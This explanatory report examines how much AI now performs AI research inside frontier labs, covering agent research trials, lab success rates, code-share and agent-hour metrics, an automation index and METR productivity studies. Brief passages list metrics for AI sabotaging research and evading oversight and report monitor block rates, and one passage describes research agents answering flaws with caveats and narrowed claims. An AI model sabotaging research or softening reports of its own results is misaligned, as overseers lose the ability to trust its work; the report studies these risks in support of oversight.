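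Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions and asked researchers who wrote the submissions to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tabular data relies on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model usage, additional computing for experiments and full web access. The submissions weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

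The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, but found a few minor results interesting and said the agents' initial ideas resembled their own. The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents began to struggle when they had to interpret their results. They dropped promising ideas after tests that were too small to be conclusive. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. Neither agent used even half of its usage budget. AI reviewers found many of the flaws the authors later criticised, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents needed to rethink their experiments, but they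 responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

The study covered two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But some faults don't depend on taste. For example, both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Repeating one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced almost all the same failures, so the choice of Claude or its tools probably doesn't explain them.

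It is less clear how much this matters to a lab. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving known metrics. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, a lab could gain a lot from agents whose papers NeurIPS would reject. Originality might matter less, but dropping an idea after an inadequate test would still do harm, since incremental work also depends on knowing which changes helped.

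### How often agents succeed inside the labs

The labs also have records of how AI performs on their researchers' real tasks. Anthropic says that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A Claude model judges these sessions and counts one as a success only if the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections.

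Anthropic uses "open-ended" for any problem without a clear specification, which may explain why its claim seems hard to square with two rejected papers. In its example, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, when the work would normally take two or three days. Nobody had told it where to look, but it could confirm the answer by checking whether the jobs stopped crashing, and research questions often have no such check.

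OpenAI groups its researchers' tasks by how long they would take a person and uses an AI agent to classify the outcomes. Between January and July 2026, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. But a person had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The data exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those tasks were also messier, the real success rate is lower.

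Ramez Naam's guest essay from September 2026, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, interprets OpenAI's chart pessimistically. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He estimates that the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time stayed at about 15 minutes from January to July. But when he extrapolates that length from GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score, he gets about four hours, 16 times as long.

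Naam presents this as a comparison of different kinds of task, but part of the gap may come from how the hours are measured. In a later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam notes that someone who knows the field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a four-hour METR task could take them as little as 24 minutes, which is much closer to 15 minutes. The four-hour figure is also extrapolated from test scores, not measured.

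The flat line is even harder to interpret, because researchers changed what they asked for. OpenAI reports that they increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting by length accounts for the longer tasks, but two tasks of ten minutes can differ greatly in difficulty. Here is an invented case in which researchers delegate 100 short tasks in each month:

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
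| Easy tasks completed | 81 of 90 | 48 of 50 |
| Hard tasks completed | 4 of 10 | 37 of 50 |
| All tasks completed | 85 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

The success rate on easy tasks rises from 90% to 96% and the rate on hard ones from 40% to 74%, but the overall rate doesn't change because a larger share of the tasks are hard. The share of easy tasks could also have grown. OpenAI reports a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs, and if those tasks are easy, they would make progress look faster than it was. The published figures don't include enough information to correct for changes in the mix of tasks. To avoid the problem, OpenAI would have to give successive models the same set of real tasks.

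The 80% threshold also doesn't capture improvement on longer tasks. In METR's formula, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours if the curve's steepness is 0.6, and eight hours if it is 0.4. The 50% horizon could therefore more than triple while the 80% horizon stayed at 15 minutes. That would be consistent with OpenAI's statement that success rates rose in several time groups.

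In a later essay, from November, Naam uses new data from OpenAI and the first comparable data from Google. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and estimates that horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. His OpenAI figure already accounts for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Even if a tenfold difference in human speed explains part of the gap, a factor of three or four remains. Naam had earlier described OpenAI's trend as flat, but he now reports growth from June to October, though far slower than the forecasts implied.

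The evidence for a gap between test results and unaided work is fairly convincing, though the size of the gap remains uncertain. The evidence that the models stopped improving at real tasks is weak. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam as arguing that AI can still automate only short chunks of research. That claim is stronger than OpenAI's data support, since agents in that data completed tasks of four to eight hours, sometimes with no intervention.

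### Why the scores run ahead

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI. Benchmarks differ from lab work in several ways that help explain this gap.

Benchmark writers have to describe each task precisely enough for a stranger to attempt it and for a program to grade it. Naam points out that this favours clear-cut tasks. A researcher's request may leave out much of what they want, and the right response may be to ask a question or to say that the experiment isn't worth running.

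Fast checking helps even more. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, and a program that tests every answer will find any correct one. Without such a program, the researcher has to work out which of the ten answers to trust, when about eight are probably wrong. The kernel and robot scores in Anthropic's suite are each the best result from multiple attempts. Ten attempts are rarely practical when checking each answer means training a large model for a week.

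Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable automatic judge would let labs train models on research too, which could bring rapid progress. The AI reviewers in their study found many of the right faults, but both papers they reviewed were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

Most benchmark tasks are also self-contained, whereas a lab's code is the shared work of many people over several years. A change that makes one program faster may break another, or solve a problem that a colleague has already solved. The tutorial, for example, was based on a technique that Anthropic's production models don't use. The model had read the relevant code but still didn't know which method the company relied on.

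A model can score well on a benchmark without being reliable enough for a research project. Benchmark tasks are separate, so each failure loses it only one task, and a model that passes 86% of them gets a respectable score. In a research project, the steps depend on each other. If a project needs ten steps and each has an independent 86% chance of success, the whole project succeeds only 22% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 90% of the time. A 13-point difference on a test can therefore separate an assistant that needs constant supervision from one that can work alone.

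A person who catches mistakes along the way can keep one error from leading to the next. Researchers can therefore delegate much longer projects than an agent could finish alone, if they can check its work faster than they could do it themselves.

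## How much of the labs' research work AI now does

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published figures on how much work their staff delegate to AI. The figures come from the companies' own records, and they differ in what they count and in what they divide it by:

| Company | What it counts | Divided by | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of code by Claude | All lines merged to production | Over 80% (May 2026) |
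| Anthropic | Code contributions by Claude | All code contributions | Over 90% (September 2026) |
| Google | New code generated by AI | All new code | 75% |
| Anthropic | Daily code per engineer | The same in 2024 | Over 45 times (July to September 2026) |
| OpenAI | Hours that agents run, in eight-hour days | Researchers' workdays | 3.1 (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Experiments | People who ran any | A record (August 2026) |
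| Anthropic | Internal use of Claude, at customer prices | Monthly staff costs | Above 1 since April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research work that Claude "leads" | All research work it rated | 26% (August 2026) |

### Shares of code

Anthropic's figure of over 80% covers lines merged into production code, the code the company runs. Its leaders had earlier given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic calls the lower figure conservative because its system for tracing authorship has gaps and because some of the lines not credited to Claude were generated by other software. But the lower figure also leaves out much of the code most relevant to research, because many of the experimental scripts researchers use to test ideas never reach production.

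Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Part of the rise from the earlier 80% figure may therefore come from a change of unit. The prospectus also does not make clear how much of Claude's code goes into production without human changes.

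AI's reported share of new code at Google has risen to 75%, from the 50% that Chan and colleagues quote from Google's parent company, Alphabet. The 75% covers the whole company, and most of Google's products have little to do with developing AI models. It shows that Google's engineers have widely adopted AI, but it doesn't measure how much of the company's AI research they have handed over to it.

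AI's share of code also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. Suppose an engineer writes as much code by hand as in 2024, and Claude adds the rest. Claude's share is 87.5% when the engineer's total output reaches 8 times the 2024 level, and 97.8% when it reaches 45 times. Between those points, Claude's output grows more than sixfold, but its share rises by only about ten percentage points.

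### Volume of code

The factors of 8 and 45 are Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic reports that the number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. The number began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

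According to the prospectus, the volume in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. A more than fivefold rise in one quarter would be extraordinary, and differences in definition may explain some of it. The earlier figure counts merged lines for a typical engineer. The later one counts contributions and is an average, which a few people running very large numbers of agents can raise considerably.

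The later figure would greatly overstate research speed if taken at face value. Anthropic's staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to Infobae. If the number of engineers grew in proportion, the company now produces about 250 times as much code as it did in 2024, but METR's central estimate is that its models improve only about twice as fast as they used to. Code volume is also rising steeply outside the labs. The code-hosting site GitHub received about one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026.

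Still, at least some of the growth in code reflects real work. Anthropic does not reward its staff for lines of code, so they have little reason to inflate the count. Many, but not all, of them think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Claude also reviews code, which a line count doesn't measure. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes, it caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

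### Hours and money

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures how long agents run. According to eWeek, OpenAI adds up the hours of every agent, including subagents started by other agents, and divides the total by eight. A figure of 3.1 therefore means 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human workday. A researcher could reach that level by starting one agent that starts four others, if all five run for five hours. The figure doesn't measure how many problems the agents work on or whether they solve them.

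Running time can fall when the agents get better. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the five agents would run for two and a half hours each, and the figure would drop from 3.1 to about 1.6. Researchers would probably use the spare capacity to start more agents, so the figure might still rise. But readers can't tell from the figure alone whether agents got faster or researchers delegated less.

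Anthropic counts agents instead of hours. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering work on its most-used internal platform, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. That is nearly six per employee, or about 17 eight-hour shifts per employee per day, because agents can work through the night. The shift figure is more than five times OpenAI's, but the two aren't directly comparable. OpenAI divides by the workdays of researchers only, and the companies may not agree on whether an agent waiting for a training run to finish counts as working.

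According to the prospectus, the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, first exceeded its monthly staff costs in April 2026. Business Standard reports that this value grew more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about once a month.

This comparison shows how heavily the company relies on its own product, but it is a poor guide to how the work divides between people and AI. Anthropic doesn't pay customer prices for its own model. The staff costs leave out pay in shares, which can be a large part of a researcher's income. The figure also covers sales and operations, where employees use Claude too. If staff switch to a more expensive model for the same tasks, the value rises even though Claude does no more work.

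### What the agents work on

OpenAI also breaks down its agents' use of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, by phase of research. Much of that use goes to coding, running evaluations, repairing research infrastructure and monitoring runs. High-level planning is still a small part, which fits the earlier evidence that models are weakest at judging what to do.

But tokens are a bad measure of planning. A decision to switch to another line of research may fit on one page, while the resulting code and logs may fill thousands. Planning would make up a tiny share of the tokens even in a lab where AI made every decision, so the low share does not prove that people still do the planning. OpenAI's statement that its researchers set the priorities is better evidence of that.

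Some of AI's work may not appear in any of these counts. Toner and colleagues describe how labs use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, tasks that once required human judgment. One lab employee told them that he used AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. A count of lines of code or agent-hours would measure the effort that went into those environments, but not whether a model learned from them.

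### Experiments

Experiment counts measure research output more closely than counts of lines of code. But OpenAI's record number of experiments per active experimenter came when computing power and agent use were both growing, and either could have caused it.

Another problem is that the denominator includes only people who ran experiments. If 40 people in a lab each run ten experiments a month and another 40 each run two, the lab runs 480 experiments a month, or six per active experimenter. If the second group stops running experiments, the total falls to 400 but the average rises to ten. The average could also fall while the total rises, since agents may allow people who never ran experiments to start running a few.

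Experiments also vary in size and value. An agent can run twenty small variants of a test where a person would have thought for an hour and run one good one. In a count of experiments, the 160 runs in which Claude re-timed identical code would have looked like a jump in productivity.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic tried to measure the division of labour between people and AI more directly. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. The first measurement, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, rates research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI.

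The scale has six levels, from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

The invented team that wants its next model to make fewer calculation errors illustrates the upper levels. At AL3, a researcher asks Claude to write a program that generates exercises, checks the program, asks for changes, and then tells Claude which training run to start. At AL4, the researcher asks Claude to find out whether such exercises reduce calculation errors, and Claude writes the program, runs the tests and reports back. At AL5, Claude would notice the errors itself, decide they were worth fixing, develop and test a remedy, and put it into the model.

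Anthropic's Claude models rated the work using internal records. These included Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. By these ratings, the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, including more than 64% at AL3. Anthropic has not found AL5 in any area it measured.

"Leads" therefore has a narrower meaning in the index than in ordinary speech, because a person still provides the aim and supervises the work. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports a similar finding from an outside assessment. METR studied the company from August to October 2026 and found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements. Research there did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs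 that these might soon matter more.

The underlying change may have been smaller than the rise from under 1% to 26% suggests, because the index measures how much work passes a threshold. For example, if a common type of task took five instructions from a researcher in February and one in August, Claude may have done 80% of the labour in February and 95% in August, but the whole task would move from AL3 to AL4. If many tasks were just below the threshold in February, a moderate improvement would have moved many of them past it within months. For the same reason, the share could soon stop rising if the remaining tasks are far below the threshold.

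The rating also depends on how closely people direct the work. People may step back because they have found the model reliable, but also because they are in a hurry or have too many agents to watch. The rating rises equally in either case, so a higher rating does not necessarily mean that the model makes fewer mistakes.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk and that no standard method exists. A Claude model might give Claude too much credit. Relying on written records could also overstate Claude's contribution, because an agent logs everything it does, while researchers may design an experiment in a conversation that nobody records. Anthropic could test for both problems by having people who took part in a sample of projects rate them independently. It could also have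 the same version of Claude rate the February and August records, so that a change of rater isn't mistaken for a change in the work.

These doubts are more about the exact share than about whether it is rising. Code, agent-hours and spending all rose steeply in 2026, so the share of the work that Claude leads very likely rose too. But the index doesn't measure time, so it can't show whether a task that Claude led took an hour or a week, or whether the next model arrived any sooner because Claude led it.

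### A high share with no gain in speed

Suppose a lab's researchers complete 100 tasks a month, all of which help improve the next model. The lab then buys access to agents, which complete another 300 tasks a month that don't help improve it, such as tidying old scripts and redrawing charts. AI now does 300 of the 400 tasks, or 75%, but the next model arrives no sooner because the researchers still complete 100 tasks a month.

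Now suppose that the agents take over 75 of the original 100 tasks instead, and the researchers use the time they save for 75 new tasks of equal value:

| | Tasks by people | Tasks by AI | AI's share | Tasks that improve the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| AI adds minor tasks | 100 | 300 | 75% | 100 |
| AI takes over useful tasks | 100 | 75 | 43% | 175 |

The lab that gains nothing reports a higher AI share (75%) than the lab that produces 75% more useful work (43%). If researchers at the first lab spend ten minutes checking each of the 300 minor tasks, they lose 50 hours a month, and research slows down.

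Automating a small share of tasks can also speed up research substantially. If five of the 100 tasks delay all the others for half of the month, and agents complete those five immediately, the lab could work almost twice as fast with an automation share of 5%.

Anthropic says that some of the work its staff do with Claude would not otherwise have happened, including building exploratory tools and doing long-postponed cleanup. In April 2026, for example, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in the company's API a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were clearly useful to customers, but they did not free up four years of research time, because Anthropic had never assigned anyone to spend four years on them.

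A count can avoid this problem by using a fixed list of tasks with fixed weights, such as the hours researchers spent on each task before they had agents. New minor tasks would then leave the share unchanged. But such a list goes out of date, because researchers with agents start to do useful things that nobody did before.

### Fourteen possible metrics

Chan and colleagues propose a wider set of measurements in four groups. The last column below separates the metrics that concern speed from those that concern AI's ability, its use, or human oversight of it:

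| Group | Metric | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1. Scores on tests of AI research skill | Ability |
| | 2. AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Ability, and speed on single tasks |
| | 3. How often oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research | Oversight |
| | 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating and sabotage | Oversight |
| | 5. Fall in the computing needed to reach a given score | Speed of progress |
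| Surveys | 6. Staff reports of AI use and productivity gains | Use, and opinions about speed |
| | 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Use |
| Operations | 8. How researchers spend their time | Use |
| | 9. Defects in AI's work, by level of oversight | Oversight |
| | 10. Incidents in which AI subverted real research | Oversight |
| Organisation | 11. Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Use, indirectly |
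| | 12. How computing power divides between activities | Use |
| | 13. Computing as a share of research spending | Use, indirectly |
| | 14. Actions that AI may take with or without approval | Use and oversight |

Only the fifth metric, algorithmic efficiency, directly tracks how fast a lab's research advances. Each company could report it for its own models. Chan and colleagues rate the metric as moderately to highly feasible, depending on whether a company has to train new models for it. The metric has the same faults as the benchmark that supplies the score, and it would reflect human discoveries as much as AI ones.

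The second and sixth metrics concern how fast people work, which is one step earlier in the chain. Controlled comparisons take a lot of work because the lab has to find skilled participants and run the same tasks several times. Surveys take little effort, but their results depend on what people believe about their own productivity.

The indirect metrics can mislead. Chan and colleagues treat a falling number of researchers as a sign of automation, but Anthropic's total staff grew more than fivefold while it handed most of its coding to Claude. A company whose employees become more productive may want more of them, so a growing staff is not evidence against automation. Computing's share of spending can falsely suggest automation, since it rises whenever a lab buys chips for a larger training run, even if AI does none of the research.

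The eighth metric, researchers' time, would help most in interpreting the figures that labs already publish. If agents write nearly all the code, time records would show whether researchers now spend half their week reviewing it or use that time for new experiments. Collecting these records requires tracking software, and Chan and colleagues note that companies would have to address employees' privacy concerns.

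Anthropic already publishes parts of a few other metrics. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power for its AI research and development went to safety work, or about 12% when counting only AI-driven research. This covers only a small part of the twelfth metric and doesn't show how much computing power the agents use in total. Anthropic also examined more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August, of which an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and about 50 of them reach a person. These figures show how often the monitors blocked or flagged something, but not how many harmful or mistaken actions they missed, which the third and ninth metrics would test.

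### The case for regular disclosure

All of these figures are public because a company chose to release them. Toner and colleagues reported on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. They argue that the existing evidence, including benchmarks, is too thin to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. Some new laws require transparency from AI companies, but they don't focus on research automation. Toner and colleagues recommend systematically collecting three kinds of indicators: broad AI capabilities, benchmarks of AI research skill, and signs of automation inside the companies.

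Their main reason is that AI research might accelerate enormously inside a company while outsiders notice little until the resulting systems begin to act in the world. Without regular figures, a lab's silence could mean either that its research has not sped up or that the lab has kept the speedup secret.

This problem has already affected an outside review. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. The lack of reports is reassuring only if such news would become public. METR also asked Anthropic for larger and more detailed staff surveys, and for indicators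 that would give earlier warning.

More data might not settle the argument about where automation leads. Toner and colleagues found that experts mostly fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress towards highly automated research and the other expecting slower progress and an early plateau. Because the camps make different assumptions about how AI research works, they can accept the same numbers and still disagree. If the AI-led share rose from 26% to 60%, the first camp would think full automation was approaching. The second could reply that the easy 60% was always going to be automated first and that the hard remainder determines how fast research moves. Evidence that could decide between these views would have to concern that remainder, such as whether AI has begun to choose research directions and whether its choices turn out well.

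The companies also have a reason to withhold data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to achieve it and so increase the risks that METR worries about. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

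His argument is reasonable for research methods, but much weaker for totals. A rival can't copy a technique by learning that Claude leads 26% of the work or that researchers spend a certain number of hours on review. Publishing high totals can also help a company commercially. Infobae cites a trade publication's comment that the code figure also serves as advertising, since Anthropic sells the coding agent that wrote the code. A company that chooses its own indicators can be expected to favour flattering ones, and the prospectus itself says that third parties have not verified several of its operating metrics.

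Anthropic has called on other labs to publish comparable measurements regularly, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor its own. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report more sensitive figures confidentially to governments, possibly as industry totals. They think this would suit figures on AI's part in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing and its share of spending. Industry totals would protect trade secrets, but they could also hide the case that most worries Toner and colleagues. If one lab out of five raised its led share from 25% to 75% while the others stayed at 25%, a simple average would rise only to 35%. A government would need each company's figures to notice a single lab pulling ahead, even if it published only the total.

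## How much faster researchers work with AI

Even if a lab knows exactly how much work its researchers hand to AI, it may not know how much more they achieve. To measure the productivity uplift, it has to compare their output with what they would have produced without AI, which nobody observes. The same working day can give an uplift of 1.7 or 3, depending on which comparison the lab uses.

### One working day, three uplifts

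In a May note on how people switch tasks when AI becomes available, METR (2026) imagines a software engineer with an eight-hour day. The engineer spends half the day on documents, which take an hour each, and half on pull requests (proposed changes to a program), which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still divides the day equally, so daily output goes from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests to 4 of each.

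| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | The old day's work takes 8 hours without AI and 4.8 with it | 1.67 |
| Uplift in value | The new day's work is worth 2.24 times as much as the old | 2.24 |
| Uplift on new tasks | The new day's work takes 24 hours without AI and 8 with it | 3 |

The value figure assumes that a day's work is worth the square root of documents times pull requests, so that a day with plenty of one and none of the other is worth nothing. In its mathematical companion note, METR defines the other two measures for any number of tasks:

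uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

Here *t* is the time each task takes, *x* is how often the person does it, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after AI.

The speedup on tasks researchers did before AI understates the increase in the value of their work, because it ignores the benefit of moving time towards tasks that AI has made quicker. The speedup on tasks they do with AI overstates the increase, because it includes work that nobody would have done if it still took as long as before. The true increase lies between the two, provided that researchers choose their tasks well and know how much AI helps with each. If they misjudge how much it helps, the order can even reverse.

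METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI, and it would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 3.9. But if the website is worth nothing to the research, the academic has done 36 useful hours of work instead of 40, and the uplift in value is 0.9.

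### A trial that found a slowdown

Fixing the task in advance is the simplest way to avoid this problem. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in which programmers wrote a small web server as quickly as possible. Those with the assistant took 56% less time. But few professionals spend their days writing small programs from scratch, and a model's training data probably includes many similar servers.

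Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task, so developers couldn't choose tasks to suit the result. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported their own working time.

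The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. That is an uplift of 0.84, or 16% less work per hour.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had done so by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their predictions of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

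Screen recordings suggest that the extra time went to writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was worse on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues found no sign that unfamiliarity with Cursor explained the result, since developers who already used it slowed down by a similar amount.

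The result is good evidence about experts making small changes to mature code with the models of early 2025. It provides little evidence about researchers writing new scripts to test ideas, where Becker and colleagues think a large speed-up is quite possible. The finding that has held up best is that experienced people used a tool for months and thought it saved them time when it had actually slowed them down.

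### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 joined, and together they contributed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these raw results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
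| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with no effect. METR still believes that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the trial understates how much.

The trial required developers to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing number refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

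A trial can greatly understate how much AI speeds up developers if they withhold even a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves half an hour on each of seven tasks and nine hours on each of the other three. If the developer submits only the seven, the work takes 66.5 hours instead of 70, an uplift of 1.05. With all ten, it takes 69.5 hours instead of 100, an uplift of 1.44.

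But the true uplift in value isn't necessarily that high, because the withheld tasks may include some that the developer would never have spent ten hours on by hand. Adding those to the trial would measure the speed-up on new tasks instead of on work the developer would have done anyway. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. Using inputs deliberately chosen to favour a high speed-up, it estimates 20%, compared with about 6% for the trial as a whole. The 20% figure isn't meant as a best guess, but it suggests that selection would have to be severe to hide a doubling of speed.

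Agents also make it harder to measure how much time AI saves. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. Timing one task at a time leaves out the benefit of running several agents at once. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing, but then people who rely on AI would have even more reason to refuse to take part.

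### What researchers say about themselves

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, so they avoid the problem of refusal. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately about speed and value. One value question was how long respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's.

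The median answer was 3× for speed and between 1.4× and 2× for value, depending on the question. The theory predicts a larger gain in speed than in value when people take on extra tasks that take little effort. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people reported a gain of at least 10× on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

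Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Developers in METR's first trial believed AI was helping them about as much at that time, but they were actually slower with it. The survey covered different people doing different work, so its respondents may have been right, but their belief alone isn't evidence of that.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The model's system card also gives a geometric mean of about 4×, so a few extreme answers don't explain the result. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was "somewhat lower", partly because of METR's findings and partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. It still considers it plausible that much of its technical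 staff does its core work several times faster with AI.

The poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude Cadillac tasks. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys nevertheless think of the tasks they do now and imagine doing those by hand. Working without AI is also becoming harder to imagine. One Anthropic employee reported not having personally written any code for about five months. Anthropic had opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use only on February 24, so respondents had used it for five weeks at most.

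Developers in the first trial believed AI made them work 1.25 times as fast, when the real figure was 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of roughly 1.5. The same error would reduce Anthropic's 4× to 2.7× and METR's 2× to 1.3×. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size. It could have shrunk as people got more practice with AI, or grown because they now have less practice working without it.

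### A staff survey under review

Anthropic also relied on staff opinion for a safety decision when its February 2026 risk report used a survey of 16 employees to help show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. As in the later survey about Mythos Preview, employees judged whether better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Although this question is about replacement rather than speed, it also requires people to judge an AI's capability from their own experience of using it.

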